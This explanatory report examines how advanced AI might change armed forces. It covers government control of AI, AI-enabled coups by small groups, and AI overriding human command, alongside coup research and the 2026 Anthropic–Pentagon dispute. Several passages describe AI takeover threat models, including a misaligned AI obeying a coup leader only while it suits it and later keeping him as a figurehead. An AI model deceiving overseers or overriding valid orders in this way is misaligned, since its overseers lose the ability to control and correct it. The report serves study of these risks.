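# Advanced AI and human armed forces: who would command, and could a few people take control?

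## What is being claimed about advanced AI and armed forces?

A state keeps armed forces to fight wars and, when its police cannot cope, to impose order at home. They are the strongest instrument of force that most rulers have, but they consist of people who can refuse orders. Soldiers desert, officers stall orders, and occasionally a general declines to send tanks into a crowd. The possibility of refusal limits what a ruler can do with an army, particularly when most soldiers would find an order intolerable.

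Researchers, officials and AI companies disagree about what would happen to both roles if artificial intelligence could do the work of soldiers, planners and commanders. As early as 1969, the political philosopher Hannah Arendt cited predictions in *Reflections on Violence* that robot soldiers would soon replace human ones. Arendt held that no government had ever rested on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler needs a secret police and its informers. Robot soldiers were the one exception she could imagine, because they might "permit one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased". Roger Berkowitz, discussing this passage in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), adds that somebody must still build, program and maintain the machines, so no tyrant acts entirely alone. But he thinks a programmer or an electrician can justify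 working for such a regime far more easily than a secret policeman can.

In this report, advanced AI means AI that outperforms top human experts at the tasks that matter for gaining or holding power, such as planning, weapons design and cyber operations. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Many writers also use artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to mean AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work, and they usually treat it as the stage before superintelligence.

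The debate is mainly about three claims. The first is that political and military leaders would control advanced AI early. The second is that, with few helpers, these leaders could use it to coerce people on a large scale. The third is that a capable enough AI would override the leaders.

### Leaders would control it early

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for early government control of superintelligence in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that superintelligence would produce new weapons and explosive economic growth, that a lead of a few months could decide a war, and that the entire American arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. He argued that no government that understood this would leave superintelligence to a start-up. He expected Washington to understand it around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after a frightening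 demonstration, and to have a national project under way by 2027 or 2028.

The state might deal with the AI companies as the Pentagon deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or press them to merge more or less voluntarily. It would not have to nationalise them. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner's reasons are that a private company cannot keep a determined foreign intelligence service from stealing its models, and that it has no tested chain of command for something that would be "at least at first, the most powerful military weapon".

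Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. In *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Herd argues that governments need not build AGI to control it, because they hold the monopoly on force. In a longer post, *Whether governments will control AGI is important* (2025), Herd imagines a couple of officials visiting each leading company and politely asking to follow its progress, with the implicit backing of export-control law. Governments could then tighten their control, and a company could escape it only if its AI improved too fast for officials to react. Herd is less sure that governments would act in time to stop the technology from spreading, or that their control would be good.

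The research group Forethought argues in *AGI and World Government* (2026) that a private company is less likely than a state to end up governing the world, because the company's home government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company and can seize it by force. However, Aschenbrenner finds it quite plausible that chief executives of private AI companies could overthrow the US government, and treats this as a reason for the state to intervene.

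Aschenbrenner trusts the American government with superintelligence because laws, courts and norms have checked its power for centuries. One of the norms he lists is that generals refuse illegal orders, but that check works only while orders have to pass through generals.

### A few people could coerce many

A president, general or chief executive who controlled advanced AI could try to use it to take power. Political scientists distinguish several ways of doing so. A coup is an illegal attempt by people inside the state, often soldiers, to seize executive power. In a self-coup, a leader who already holds office illegally seizes more power, for instance by shutting down parliament. In backsliding, an elected government gradually removes the checks on its own power, and each step may look lawful.

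All of these take the labour of people who might refuse. A coup needs some troops to act and others to stay in barracks. A self-coup needs police and soldiers who will ignore a court. Backsliding can happen with few soldiers, but it needs prosecutors, censors and clerks. Afterwards, the ruler still depends on people who might refuse to watch the opposition, guard the prisoners or keep the economy running.

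Advanced AI could take over much of this work. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once somebody has activated them, would replace soldiers who might not fire. Software that reads everyone's messages would replace informers. If AI also ran the offices and factories, a general strike would lose most of its effect. *Extreme power concentration*, by 80,000 Hours, describes an end point in which AI systems are spread across the economy, the government and the military, and a tiny number of people control them without effective oversight. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) ranks the danger as comparable in importance to a takeover by AI itself.

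The claim requires only that the people whose consent matters shrink from hundreds of thousands to a group small enough for the ruler to pick for loyalty. The ruler would still have some helpers, such as Berkowitz's programmers and electricians. Someone can believe the claim and still support military automation. Fisher, in *Liberty by Design*, wants the United States to automate its forces to stay ahead of China, but fears that it will automate the military and the executive branch while leaving the checks on them unchanged. That would give its leaders power that citizens might never get back.

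### The AI would not stay under command

People who hold the rival view doubt that a sufficiently capable AI would take orders from a president or anybody else. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that people will by default lose control of superhuman AI if they build it. The underlying problem is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Misalignment in an office assistant may result in a bad memo, but in a system that plans better than the general staff and also runs the weapons, it could lead to override, in which the AI acts against valid human orders or makes them ineffective.

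The word "valid" in that definition means that an AI would not be overriding its commanders if it refused an illegal order to fire on demonstrators, as one hopes a soldier would.

Misalignment alone does not imply that an AI would override human command, either. The essay *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that powerful agents with different goals often settle into arrangements other than conquest, and that a misaligned AGI would more likely cooperate with people or keep out of their way. The strong claim therefore also assumes that the AI would gain by taking control away from people and would win if they resisted. Even without a takeover, commanders would not be in control of weapons that cooperated only when it served the weapons' own goals.

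AI could override human commanders without anything that looks like a mutiny. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argues in a paper called "Control Inversion" that AI gives people power only while it works as a tool, and that it absorbs power instead as it becomes more general and autonomous. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, takes this to imply that humanity could survive the change and still end up disempowered. Aguirre's essay "Keep the Future Human" argues that in war, generals who fear that the enemy will gain a decisive advantage may have to defer to AI constantly or put it in charge. Each delegation could be a sensible decision by a human officer, but after enough of them the officers' orders would no longer have much effect, even though they still held their ranks.

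### Where the claims conflict

Early control and override are compatible because "control" can mean either custody or obedience. A government has custody of an AI if it owns the data centres, guards them and decides who gets in. Obedience means that the AI does what the government tells it, which custody does not guarantee. Aschenbrenner's argument in Situational Awareness is nearly all about custody. He acknowledges that obedience is an unsolved problem, since people would need a way to trust billions of superintelligent agents that would soon be running the economy and the military.

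The sharper conflict is between the claim that a few people could use AI to coerce everyone else and the claim that AI would override human control. A president can rule through machine soldiers only if they obey the president. If highly capable AI obeys no one, the plan fails, and the president loses control along with everyone else. Scott Alexander made this point early, in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), complaining that both sides of a debate about who should "use" superintelligence spoke of it as if it were a microwave. Alexander thought people were so unlikely to be able to control superintelligence that it would be good news if even a villain could.

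In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on very rapid AI progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse list takeover by AI and takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as separate dangers, and reject the common view that everything depends on alignment. They seem right, because making AI reliably obedient would remove much of the danger that it overrides its human commanders, but would also give a would-be dictator the obedient force he lacked.

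How much the two claims conflict depends on how capable the AI is. Advanced AI may be enough to replace an army, while defeating the army's owners may take something closer to superintelligence. If AI reaches the first level before the second, a few people could rule through obedient machines in the meantime. If it reaches both at once, AI strong enough to carry out a coup would also be strong enough to keep power for itself.

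Both claims could also come true one after the other. A leader who has custody of the best AI and wants to seize power might replace military officers with AI systems, knowing that most officers would refuse to take part. That would also remove the people who might have noticed that the AI was misaligned, or switched it off. A participant in the online discussion of Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's report argued that a coup leader has to trust the AI, and cannot easily use people to keep it in check when most people oppose the coup. If the AI stopped obeying some time after the leader took the capital, the leader would have no human force left to call on.

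The same participant said it would be reassuring if AI systems seized a country and then handed power back to the person who had ordered the takeover, because that would suggest that alignment was working. Another replied that a misaligned AI which had found people useful for taking over the United States might continue to find them useful for a while. This reply is persuasive because the leader and a power-seeking AI would have the same goal during the coup, so the AI's obedience then is poor evidence of how it would behave afterwards. The leader might believe they were in charge while the AI kept them as a figurehead because foreign governments would rather deal with a human.

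The order of events also affects what people should try to prevent. One argument in that discussion assumed that a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover nearly all of it. Suppose a human takeover also ended the race to build AI, and so prevented an AI takeover. Anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover above 10 percent should then prefer the human takeover, because the certain loss of a tenth would be smaller than the expected loss from the AI. The argument fails if a coup instead leads to an AI takeover, because the world would then lose a tenth of the value first and most of the rest later.

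### Four futures for an armed force

The claims imply different futures for the army as an institution. The table sorts them by who gives the orders and who could still refuse them.

| Future | Who gives orders | Who carries them out | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| People command and use AI tools | Officers at every rank | Soldiers, with AI helping to plan, aim and supply | Soldiers and officers throughout the force |
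| Machines replace soldiers, but a few people command | A leader or small group | Autonomous weapons and AI staff | The few commanders and some technicians |
| Machines act under no human command | AI systems | Machines | Nobody whose refusal would have any effect |
| The force disbands | Nobody | Nobody | The question no longer arises |

An army that uses AI tools differs from one in which a few people command machines more in headcount than in technology. If an army owned thousands of autonomous weapons but still needed thousands of officers to decide when to activate them, much of the old limit on the commander would survive, because the officers could refuse. That limit would disappear if one person could activate the whole arsenal. Remote-controlled drones, which Berkowitz treated in 2013 as prototypes of Arendt's robot soldiers, preserve the limit as long as a human pilot chooses the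 target, since the pilot can also refuse.

It would be harder to tell when machines were no longer under human command. They could carry out a ruler's orders, and nothing would look wrong until the ruler asked for something that the AI had reason not to do. An army could also lose human command without a dictator first taking control, if people constantly deferred to its AI tools, as Aguirre describes.

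An outside actor could force a country to disband its armed forces. Forethought speculates that the first project to build superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all other actors, and might then "bloodlessly disarm all other military powers". The defeated states' armies would be disbanded while the winner kept its own. If the winner became what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making authority at the highest level of world order, whether human or machine, it would have no foreign enemy to arm against, but it might still want a force to use on its own subjects.

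## Why have rulers needed soldiers who are willing to obey?

Rulers rely on soldiers who can overthrow them or stand aside while a crowd does. Political scientists have studied both cases, and many of their findings are about how soldiers expect other soldiers to act.

### Officers watch each other

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh examines why about half of coups fail, using 300 hours of interviews with participants and a list of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. According to a review in War on the Rocks, Singh argues that an officer in the middle of a coup is mostly trying to work out which side the other officers will take, so he rejects other scholars' comparisons of coups to battles or violent elections. Game theorists call the officer's problem a coordination game. In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019),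 Singh says that officers choosing a side want above all to avoid a civil war.

A simple example with made-up numbers shows why expectations matter so much. Suppose an officer gains 1 (which might be a promotion) by joining a coup that succeeds, loses 3 (which might be a long prison sentence) by joining one that fails, and gets 0 by staying out. If *p* is the chance of success, joining is worth *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3. That is more than zero only if *p* is above 0.75, so the officer joins only if success seems at least that likely. An officer who would be glad to see the government fall, but who thinks the coup has a 65 percent chance of success, does not join.

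Plotters can lower that threshold by threatening to punish everyone who stays out. If staying out then has a payoff of −1 when the coup succeeds, the officer should join whenever *p* − 3(1 − *p*) is greater than −*p*. The threshold drops to 60 percent, so the officer who put the chances at 65 percent now joins.

A coup's chance of success also depends on whether officers decide to join it. If they all expect each other to join, the coup will probably succeed, so each of them has a good reason to join. The same officers, with the same opinion of the government, would stay out if they all expected each other to do so, and the coup would probably fail.

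This is why plotters so often head for the television station. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook* that when plotters claim to be in control, they usually aren't yet, and that they make the claim to create self-fulfilling expectations. Commanders who believe the plotters have won will support them and suppress any opposition, so the plotters do win. If the plotters honestly announced that a third of the army supported them, that would be far below the level of support most officers need to see before joining.

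If plotters telephoned each commander instead, no commander would know what the others had heard. A broadcast creates common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces this part of Singh's argument to Michael Chwe's work on how public rituals help people coordinate.

The trick can fail if somebody contradicts the plotters in public. During the attempted coup in Turkey in 2016, the plotters shut down CNN Türk only after President Erdoğan had appeared on it. In Benin, armed men announced on state television on 7 December 2025 that they had seized control, but the government was back in control a day later, according to allAfrica's *Coup Contagion*. ADF Magazine credits the government's recovery to regional security forces and the Nigerian Air Force, whose intervention would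 have been hard for wavering officers to overlook.

The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* questions how much coordination explains. It discusses a coup that Singh uses as evidence, in which mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters, and reasonably treats this as a case of loyalty rather than messaging. The practical problem for the plotters is much the same, though, because either loyalty or doubt can deprive them of the support they need.

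### How often coups succeed

The standard count of coups comes from Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). They count only overt attempts to unseat the sitting executive, and treat a coup as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. They admit that the seven-day rule is somewhat arbitrary, but under it the 1991 Soviet coup, which deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, counts as a failure.

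Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier lists, checked them against news archives and removed events that did not fit their definition. This left 457 coup attempts in 94 countries, of which 227, or 49.7 percent, succeeded. Africa had 169 attempts, the Americas 145 and Europe only 12. Attempts have become rarer since the mid-1960s, but two-thirds of those from 2003 to 2010 succeeded.

Coups have continued since then. DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) reports two coups and a foiled attempt within eight weeks at the end of 2025. Powell and Thyne, who still update their data, tentatively added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026.

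Powell and Thyne's success rate of one half covers only plots that led to an overt move. Plotters who expect to fail presumably tend not to try, so the rate doesn't show that a typical conspiracy has an even chance. Powell and Thyne also removed 52 self-coups, so their figures describe how soldiers and officials remove a leader and are of little help in judging how often a leader could use soldiers to stay in power.

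A coup can succeed with very few troops. About 500 soldiers toppled Kwame Nkrumah, the president of Ghana, in February 1966. Robert Dowse puts the army's strength then at about 600 officers and 14,000 other ranks, so the plotters used less than 4 percent of it. In Dahomey, now Benin, 60 paratroopers were enough to remove the president in December 1967.

The 500 soldiers in Ghana won because some 14,000 others did not fight them, and the new government then needed those others, along with the police, to run the country. This case therefore does not show that a ruler needs only 500 loyal soldiers.

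### The guardian's dilemma

An army that can defeat the ruler's enemies can usually defeat the ruler too. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma, and they have generally assumed that it gets worse as the enemies get stronger, because the ruler then needs a bigger army. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) modeled the problem mathematically in *The Guardianship Dilemma* and reached a different conclusion.

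In their model, a ruler picks a general and decides how strong an army to give him. The general then either stays loyal or attempts a coup. Whoever holds power afterwards must face a foreign or domestic enemy, a step that the usual account leaves out. After soldiers overthrew Mali's president in March 2012, for example, the new government still had to deal with the Tuareg rebellion in the north.

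Let the army have strength *S*, the ruler's own guards strength 1 and the enemy strength *T*. The army beats the guards with probability *S*/(*S* + 1) and the enemy with probability *S*/(*S* + *T*). Ruling is worth 1 to the general, serving the ruler is worth *b*, and defeat is worth 0. Attempting a coup costs him *c*. He stays loyal if

*b* × *S*/(*S* + *T*) ≥ *S*/(*S* + 1) × *S*/(*S* + *T*) − *c*.

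The left side is what he can expect from loyalty, and the right side what he can expect from a coup. McMahon and Slantchev set *b* at 0.25 and *c* at 0.30 in their charts. With those values, consider an army of strength 4, which would win a coup 80 percent of the time:

| Enemy's strength | Value of staying loyal | Value of a coup | What the general does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.10 | Stays loyal |
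| 1 | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 | 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.34 | Attempts a coup |

An army that is dangerous to its ruler when the enemy is weak is safe when the enemy is strong, because a general who seized power would then have only an even chance of keeping it.

McMahon and Slantchev find that coups never happen if the ruler and the general both know how strong the enemy is, because the ruler can work out how large an army is safe. Against an enemy of strength 1, the ruler in this example would ideally want an army of strength 3, but the general would turn on her, so she stops at about 2.2, which keeps her safe from the general but leaves the country less well defended.

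Coups happen in the model because generals often know more about the enemy than rulers do. If a ruler wrongly believes the enemy is strong, she builds a large army, and a general who knows better uses it against her. If she wrongly believes the enemy is weak, she has nothing to fear from the general but may lose the war. McMahon and Slantchev therefore expect coups to be most common in long periods of peace, when there is little evidence to settle such disagreements. They cite two studies that found fewer coups in countries at war or in crisis, though those studies offer other explanations.

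McMahon and Slantchev stress that their model does not describe coups in general. The general in their model never has to persuade anyone, since his army goes wherever he sends it, whereas the plotters Singh describes must first win over or neutralise hundreds of other people. McMahon and Slantchev acknowledge that a very large and complicated army might be harder to turn against a ruler for this reason, and suggest that this might explain why the Soviet, Chinese and North Korean armies stayed out of politics. They think such cases are exceptional. An army of machines that all obeyed one person would be closer to their model than any human army has been.

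### How rulers protect themselves

Rulers have developed many ways to make coups harder, a practice political scientists call coup-proofing. James Quinlivan of the RAND Corporation described in 1999 how the governments of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria did it. They gave sensitive posts to relatives and members of trusted communities, built a second army alongside the regular one, and set up several security agencies that watched the soldiers and each other. Saddam Hussein, for example, relied heavily on Iraq's Sunni Arab minority. Muammar Qaddafi, who had himself come to power in a coup, deliberately kept the Libyan army weak.

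Scholars often add that such rulers promote loyal but incompetent officers. McMahon and Slantchev doubt that this makes sense, because a ruler gets more security for the money by hiring a capable general and giving him fewer troops.

One of these methods is counterbalancing, in which a ruler sets up presidential guards, militarised police or militias as a counterweight to the regular army. In *Preventing Coups d'état*, Erica De Bruin (2018) combined data on security forces in many countries with sixteen case studies. She found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist and much less by making it hard for different forces to coordinate.

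This fits Singh's account. Members of a presidential guard may lose their jobs, or worse, if the president falls, so they have a reason to shoot back. Once other officers expect shooting, the plotters can no longer promise a quick and bloodless victory.

However, De Bruin (2020) warns in a later book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, that regular soldiers resent the rival forces, and that this resentment can provoke new coup attempts. A reviewer for the Peace Research Institute Oslo was unimpressed by how well counterbalancing prevents coups, and takes De Bruin's results to point the same way. Counterbalancing makes coup attempts more likely to fail, but not necessarily less frequent. The rival forces are also made up of people, whom the ruler has to keep happy too.

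### When soldiers face a crowd

A general who does not want to risk a coup can still let the ruler fall by keeping the troops in barracks during an uprising. Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to change a regime, end an occupation or win independence. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had clearly helped cause that result. By that standard, 53 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of violent ones.

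They also recorded whether the security forces defected, counting only large and systematic breakdowns in carrying out the regime's orders. When a government used violence against a campaign, such defections more than quadrupled the campaign's chances of success. Defections occurred in about 52 percent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 percent of the successful violent ones.

Those numbers also mean that nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without mass defections. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civilians and bureaucrats may have changed sides instead, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989.

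Stephan and Chenoweth could not include campaigns that a government crushed before anyone noticed them, so their success rates are probably too high. Because they recorded each campaign only at its peak, they call their causal claims tentative. Soldiers may also defect because they see that the regime is about to lose, in which case defections would partly be a sign of a campaign's success as well as a cause of it.

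Researchers also disagree about what makes soldiers defect. Stephan and Chenoweth expected nonviolent campaigns to produce more defections, but found no significant effect. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates argue in *Disaggregating Defection* (2025) that earlier studies lumped together different kinds of disloyalty. In their data, nonviolent campaigns make soldiers more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw support from it. Desertion and switching sides are more common in violent campaigns. One likely reason is that an armed rebel group gives a deserter somewhere to go.

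An army that mutinies does not always help the protesters. Sean Paul Ashley looked at nonviolent revolutions between 1945 and 2013 and found that when the security forces had defected, coups and civil wars were more likely afterwards and the new regimes were less democratic. Madagascar may turn out to be an example. During a mass uprising led by young people in October 2025, an elite army unit called CAPSAT removed the president and installed a colonel.

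### Did mass armies give people power?

Soldiers may also have influenced rulers by being needed. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued in *Military Organization and Society* (1954) that inequality tends to fall as a state uses a larger share of its population for war. He called this share the military participation ratio. A king who hires a few thousand knights or mercenaries can ignore the peasants, but a government that needs millions of its citizens to fight has to keep them reasonably willing, perhaps by offering them votes, pensions or heavier taxes on the rich.

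In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage used data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 to study why armies grew so large. They attribute the growth mainly to railways, which let states move and feed enormous numbers of men. They found little evidence that the French Revolution, which many historians credit with inventing the mass army, was a turning point in levels of mobilisation. In the late twentieth century, missiles and other precise long-range weapons made large numbers of soldiers less useful, and armies shrank. If Andreski was right, some of ordinary people's bargaining power came from a stage in military technology that has been ending for decades, for reasons other than AI.

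The argument is plausible, but the historical evidence for it is mixed. Hitler and Stalin also had mass armies, and their soldiers got no say in government in return. Countries that extended the vote while building mass armies were also industrialising, and their workers were forming unions, so it is hard to tell how much the armies contributed. Rights have also outlasted the mass armies that may have helped win them. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and no one lost the vote as a result.

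Broad recruitment could restrain a ruler more directly if conscripts are reluctant to shoot people like their own families. *Divided loyalty* (Margulies and Johnson, 2025) examines this idea with daily data on protests, and also considers how such reluctance affects the decision to deploy the army at all. A ruler who expects soldiers to hold back may never send them out. Lists of refused orders would then understate how much refusal matters, because they omit orders that were never given.

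### Manila and Beijing

In February 1986, President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines claimed victory in an election that his opponents called fraudulent. His defence minister and a senior general broke with him and barricaded themselves in two military camps in Manila. Hundreds of thousands of people filled the avenue between the camps. Marines in armoured vehicles reached the crowd and turned back rather than drive through it. The next day Colonel Braulio Balbas, whose artillery was in range of the rebels' headquarters, received orders to fire. He stalled, telling his superiors that he was still positioning the guns, and never fired. Helicopter crews sent against the rebels landed at their camp and joined them. Marcos left the country on 25 February.

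Three years later the Chinese leadership ordered the army to clear protesters from the centre of Beijing. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into the city. His superiors replaced him, and a court martial later sent him to prison. His soldiers went in without him on the night of 3 June 1989 and shot their way along the main road towards Tiananmen Square. The army killed at least several hundred people in Beijing, and some estimates are far higher.

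Xu's refusal was at least as brave as Balbas's but far less effective. Like an officer attempting a coup, he needed others to join him. By the time Balbas stalled, anyone in Manila with a radio knew that senior commanders had changed sides, so other officers could join them with a fair chance of ending up among the winners. Xu acted before any other commander had openly refused, and the leadership removed him before his example could spread. It also brought in troops from many different armies so that it did not have to rely on any one of them.

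Officers in established democracies may not find the choice much clearer. *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (Maurer, 2025) describes the legal confusion that would follow if a senior American commander defied an apparently lawful presidential order to use force at home. The officer would be protecting civil rights by breaking the rule that elected civilians control the army.

### The missing case

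No dataset on coups or uprisings includes a force that could fight without people, so researchers cannot estimate how often such a force would obey, or how many people it would take to stop one. At best, they can identify which of soldiers' reasons for restraint would no longer apply. Machines have no relatives in the crowd, and those that take orders from the same person do not need to guess what the others will do.

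The record is also unclear about why soldiers hold back. Balbas may have acted from conscience, from fear of being on the losing side, or from both, and a dataset would show the same refusal in each case. The difference would matter to anyone hoping to build an AI that refuses such orders, because an AI has no career or family to lose and would have to refuse on principle.

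## Who would control advanced AI first: companies, presidents or generals?

A machine army would strengthen whoever the machines obeyed, and that might not be the president. Private companies train the most capable AI models, and the American armed forces use them under contract. Aschenbrenner and Herd expect the government to take control early, but to do so, officials would have to take it from those companies or persuade them to share it.

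Most of the evidence so far comes from the United States, where Anthropic, maker of the AI model Claude, spent much of 2026 in a dispute with the Pentagon over what the military could use Claude for.

### What a government can do to an AI company

The most drastic step is nationalisation, in which the state takes over a company. American presidents have tried this in wartime. Woodrow Wilson took over the running of the railways in December 1917, and the government kept them until 1920. Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to keep them working during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. A seized AI company might be less useful to the government than a steel mill, since its researchers could resign and take much of their knowledge with them.

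Existing laws can give governments some of the same control. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, a US president can make companies put defence orders ahead of other orders. Export-control law lets officials decide which technologies may go to foreigners, and American rules can treat sharing a technology with a foreign employee in California as an export.

On 21 June 2026, officials used that law to force Anthropic, a leading AI company, to block access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war*. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *concerning macrostrategic implications of fable 5 export*, calls this the first use of export controls on an AI model. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company had to suspend its own access as well as the public's. The essay, which is critical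 of the government, blames the order on a narrow jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards) that also affected other leading models. The Washington Examiner considered the order legally dubious because officials were using an export law to stop Americans from using an American model at home.

The order did not stop Anthropic from announcing a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, in November. Still, officials had cut off access to a leading model without owning any part of the company, a much stronger step than the polite visits Herd imagined. An export order can only stop people from using a model, however. A president who wanted AI to plan a war or a coup would need either the company's cooperation or a copy of the model and people who could run it.

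Forethought expects that a private AGI project would eventually become a government one, but hastily and without involving other countries. It would prefer governments to lead from the start. Whoever builds the first AGI must decide what principles to train it on, and in a company that decision would by default fall to the chief executive or the board. A chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. Forethought accepts that the same worry applies to a president, so it would like a coalition of democracies to run the project. The other members could then object if one of them became more authoritarian.

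Aschenbrenner's forecast looks about half right so far. Officials began treating the leading models as a security matter in 2026, about when he expected. They have not merged the companies or moved the researchers to a secure site, but his date for that national project has not yet arrived. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which would be surprising if a government takeover were imminent.

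### Why officials still depend on companies

One reason to doubt that states would control advanced AI first is that companies have the people and computers to train it, while armed forces do not train comparable models themselves. Military contractors also build models like Claude into products they sell to the government, so the Pentagon can come to depend on an AI company without buying anything from it directly.

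Seizing the best model might not give a government much of a lead, either. A rival with ordinary access to a model can ask it a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The copy is usually weaker than the original but far cheaper to make. Some companies, many of them Chinese, also publish models that anyone can download, and no government can recall them.

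American officials slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, which take rare materials and enormous plants to make, but failed in the 1990s to contain strong encryption, which is only software. A finished AI model is also software, but training a better one takes scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, which a government can monitor. A government might therefore find it easier to control who builds the next model than who has existing ones. Early control will not matter much if AI improves slowly, because rivals will catch up, but it might matter enormously if Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of a few months could decide a war.

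### A contract with two exceptions

The Anthropic dispute tested how much a supplier can refuse. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

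By then the company had Claude Gov, a version for national security work with looser terms than its commercial product. The military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth (whom the administration now calls the Secretary of War) ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

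Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. For example, an official may lawfully read one person's public posts, but until recently there was little need to consider software that could read everyone's.

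The argument about weapons is mainly about the quality of the product, which the people who train Claude are well placed to judge. The argument about surveillance is more political, since it concerns how closely a government should watch its own citizens. Anthropic may well be right, but building AI gives a company no special authority on that question.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon keep a supplier's products out of its systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out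 that these threats were inconsistent, because one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

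Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the latest draft of the contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

### The Pentagon's objection

Michael had given the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and he complained that the company wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If they meant that, a commander with minutes to act could have had to wait for a company executive's approval.

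Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked this to the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

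The fear of sabotage had little basis. Lin found that once Anthropic hands over a model, the company cannot see what the military asks the model, alter it or shut it down. The military's copy does not change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before they approve it. The limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

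The Pentagon has a better argument than the one about sabotage. AFPI, the America First Policy Institute, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. Joel Thayer, its senior fellow for AI, argues that a company is free to criticise the government or decline its business, but should not become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Unlike a president, Anthropic's chief executive cannot be voted out. People who like Amodei's two limits might feel differently about a supplier that forbade the army to use its AI to defend an ally.

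This is a good reason for the Pentagon to switch suppliers, but a weaker one for trying to stop every military contractor from doing business with Anthropic. Nobody disputes that the Pentagon may switch, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do so.

### Two laws and two rulings

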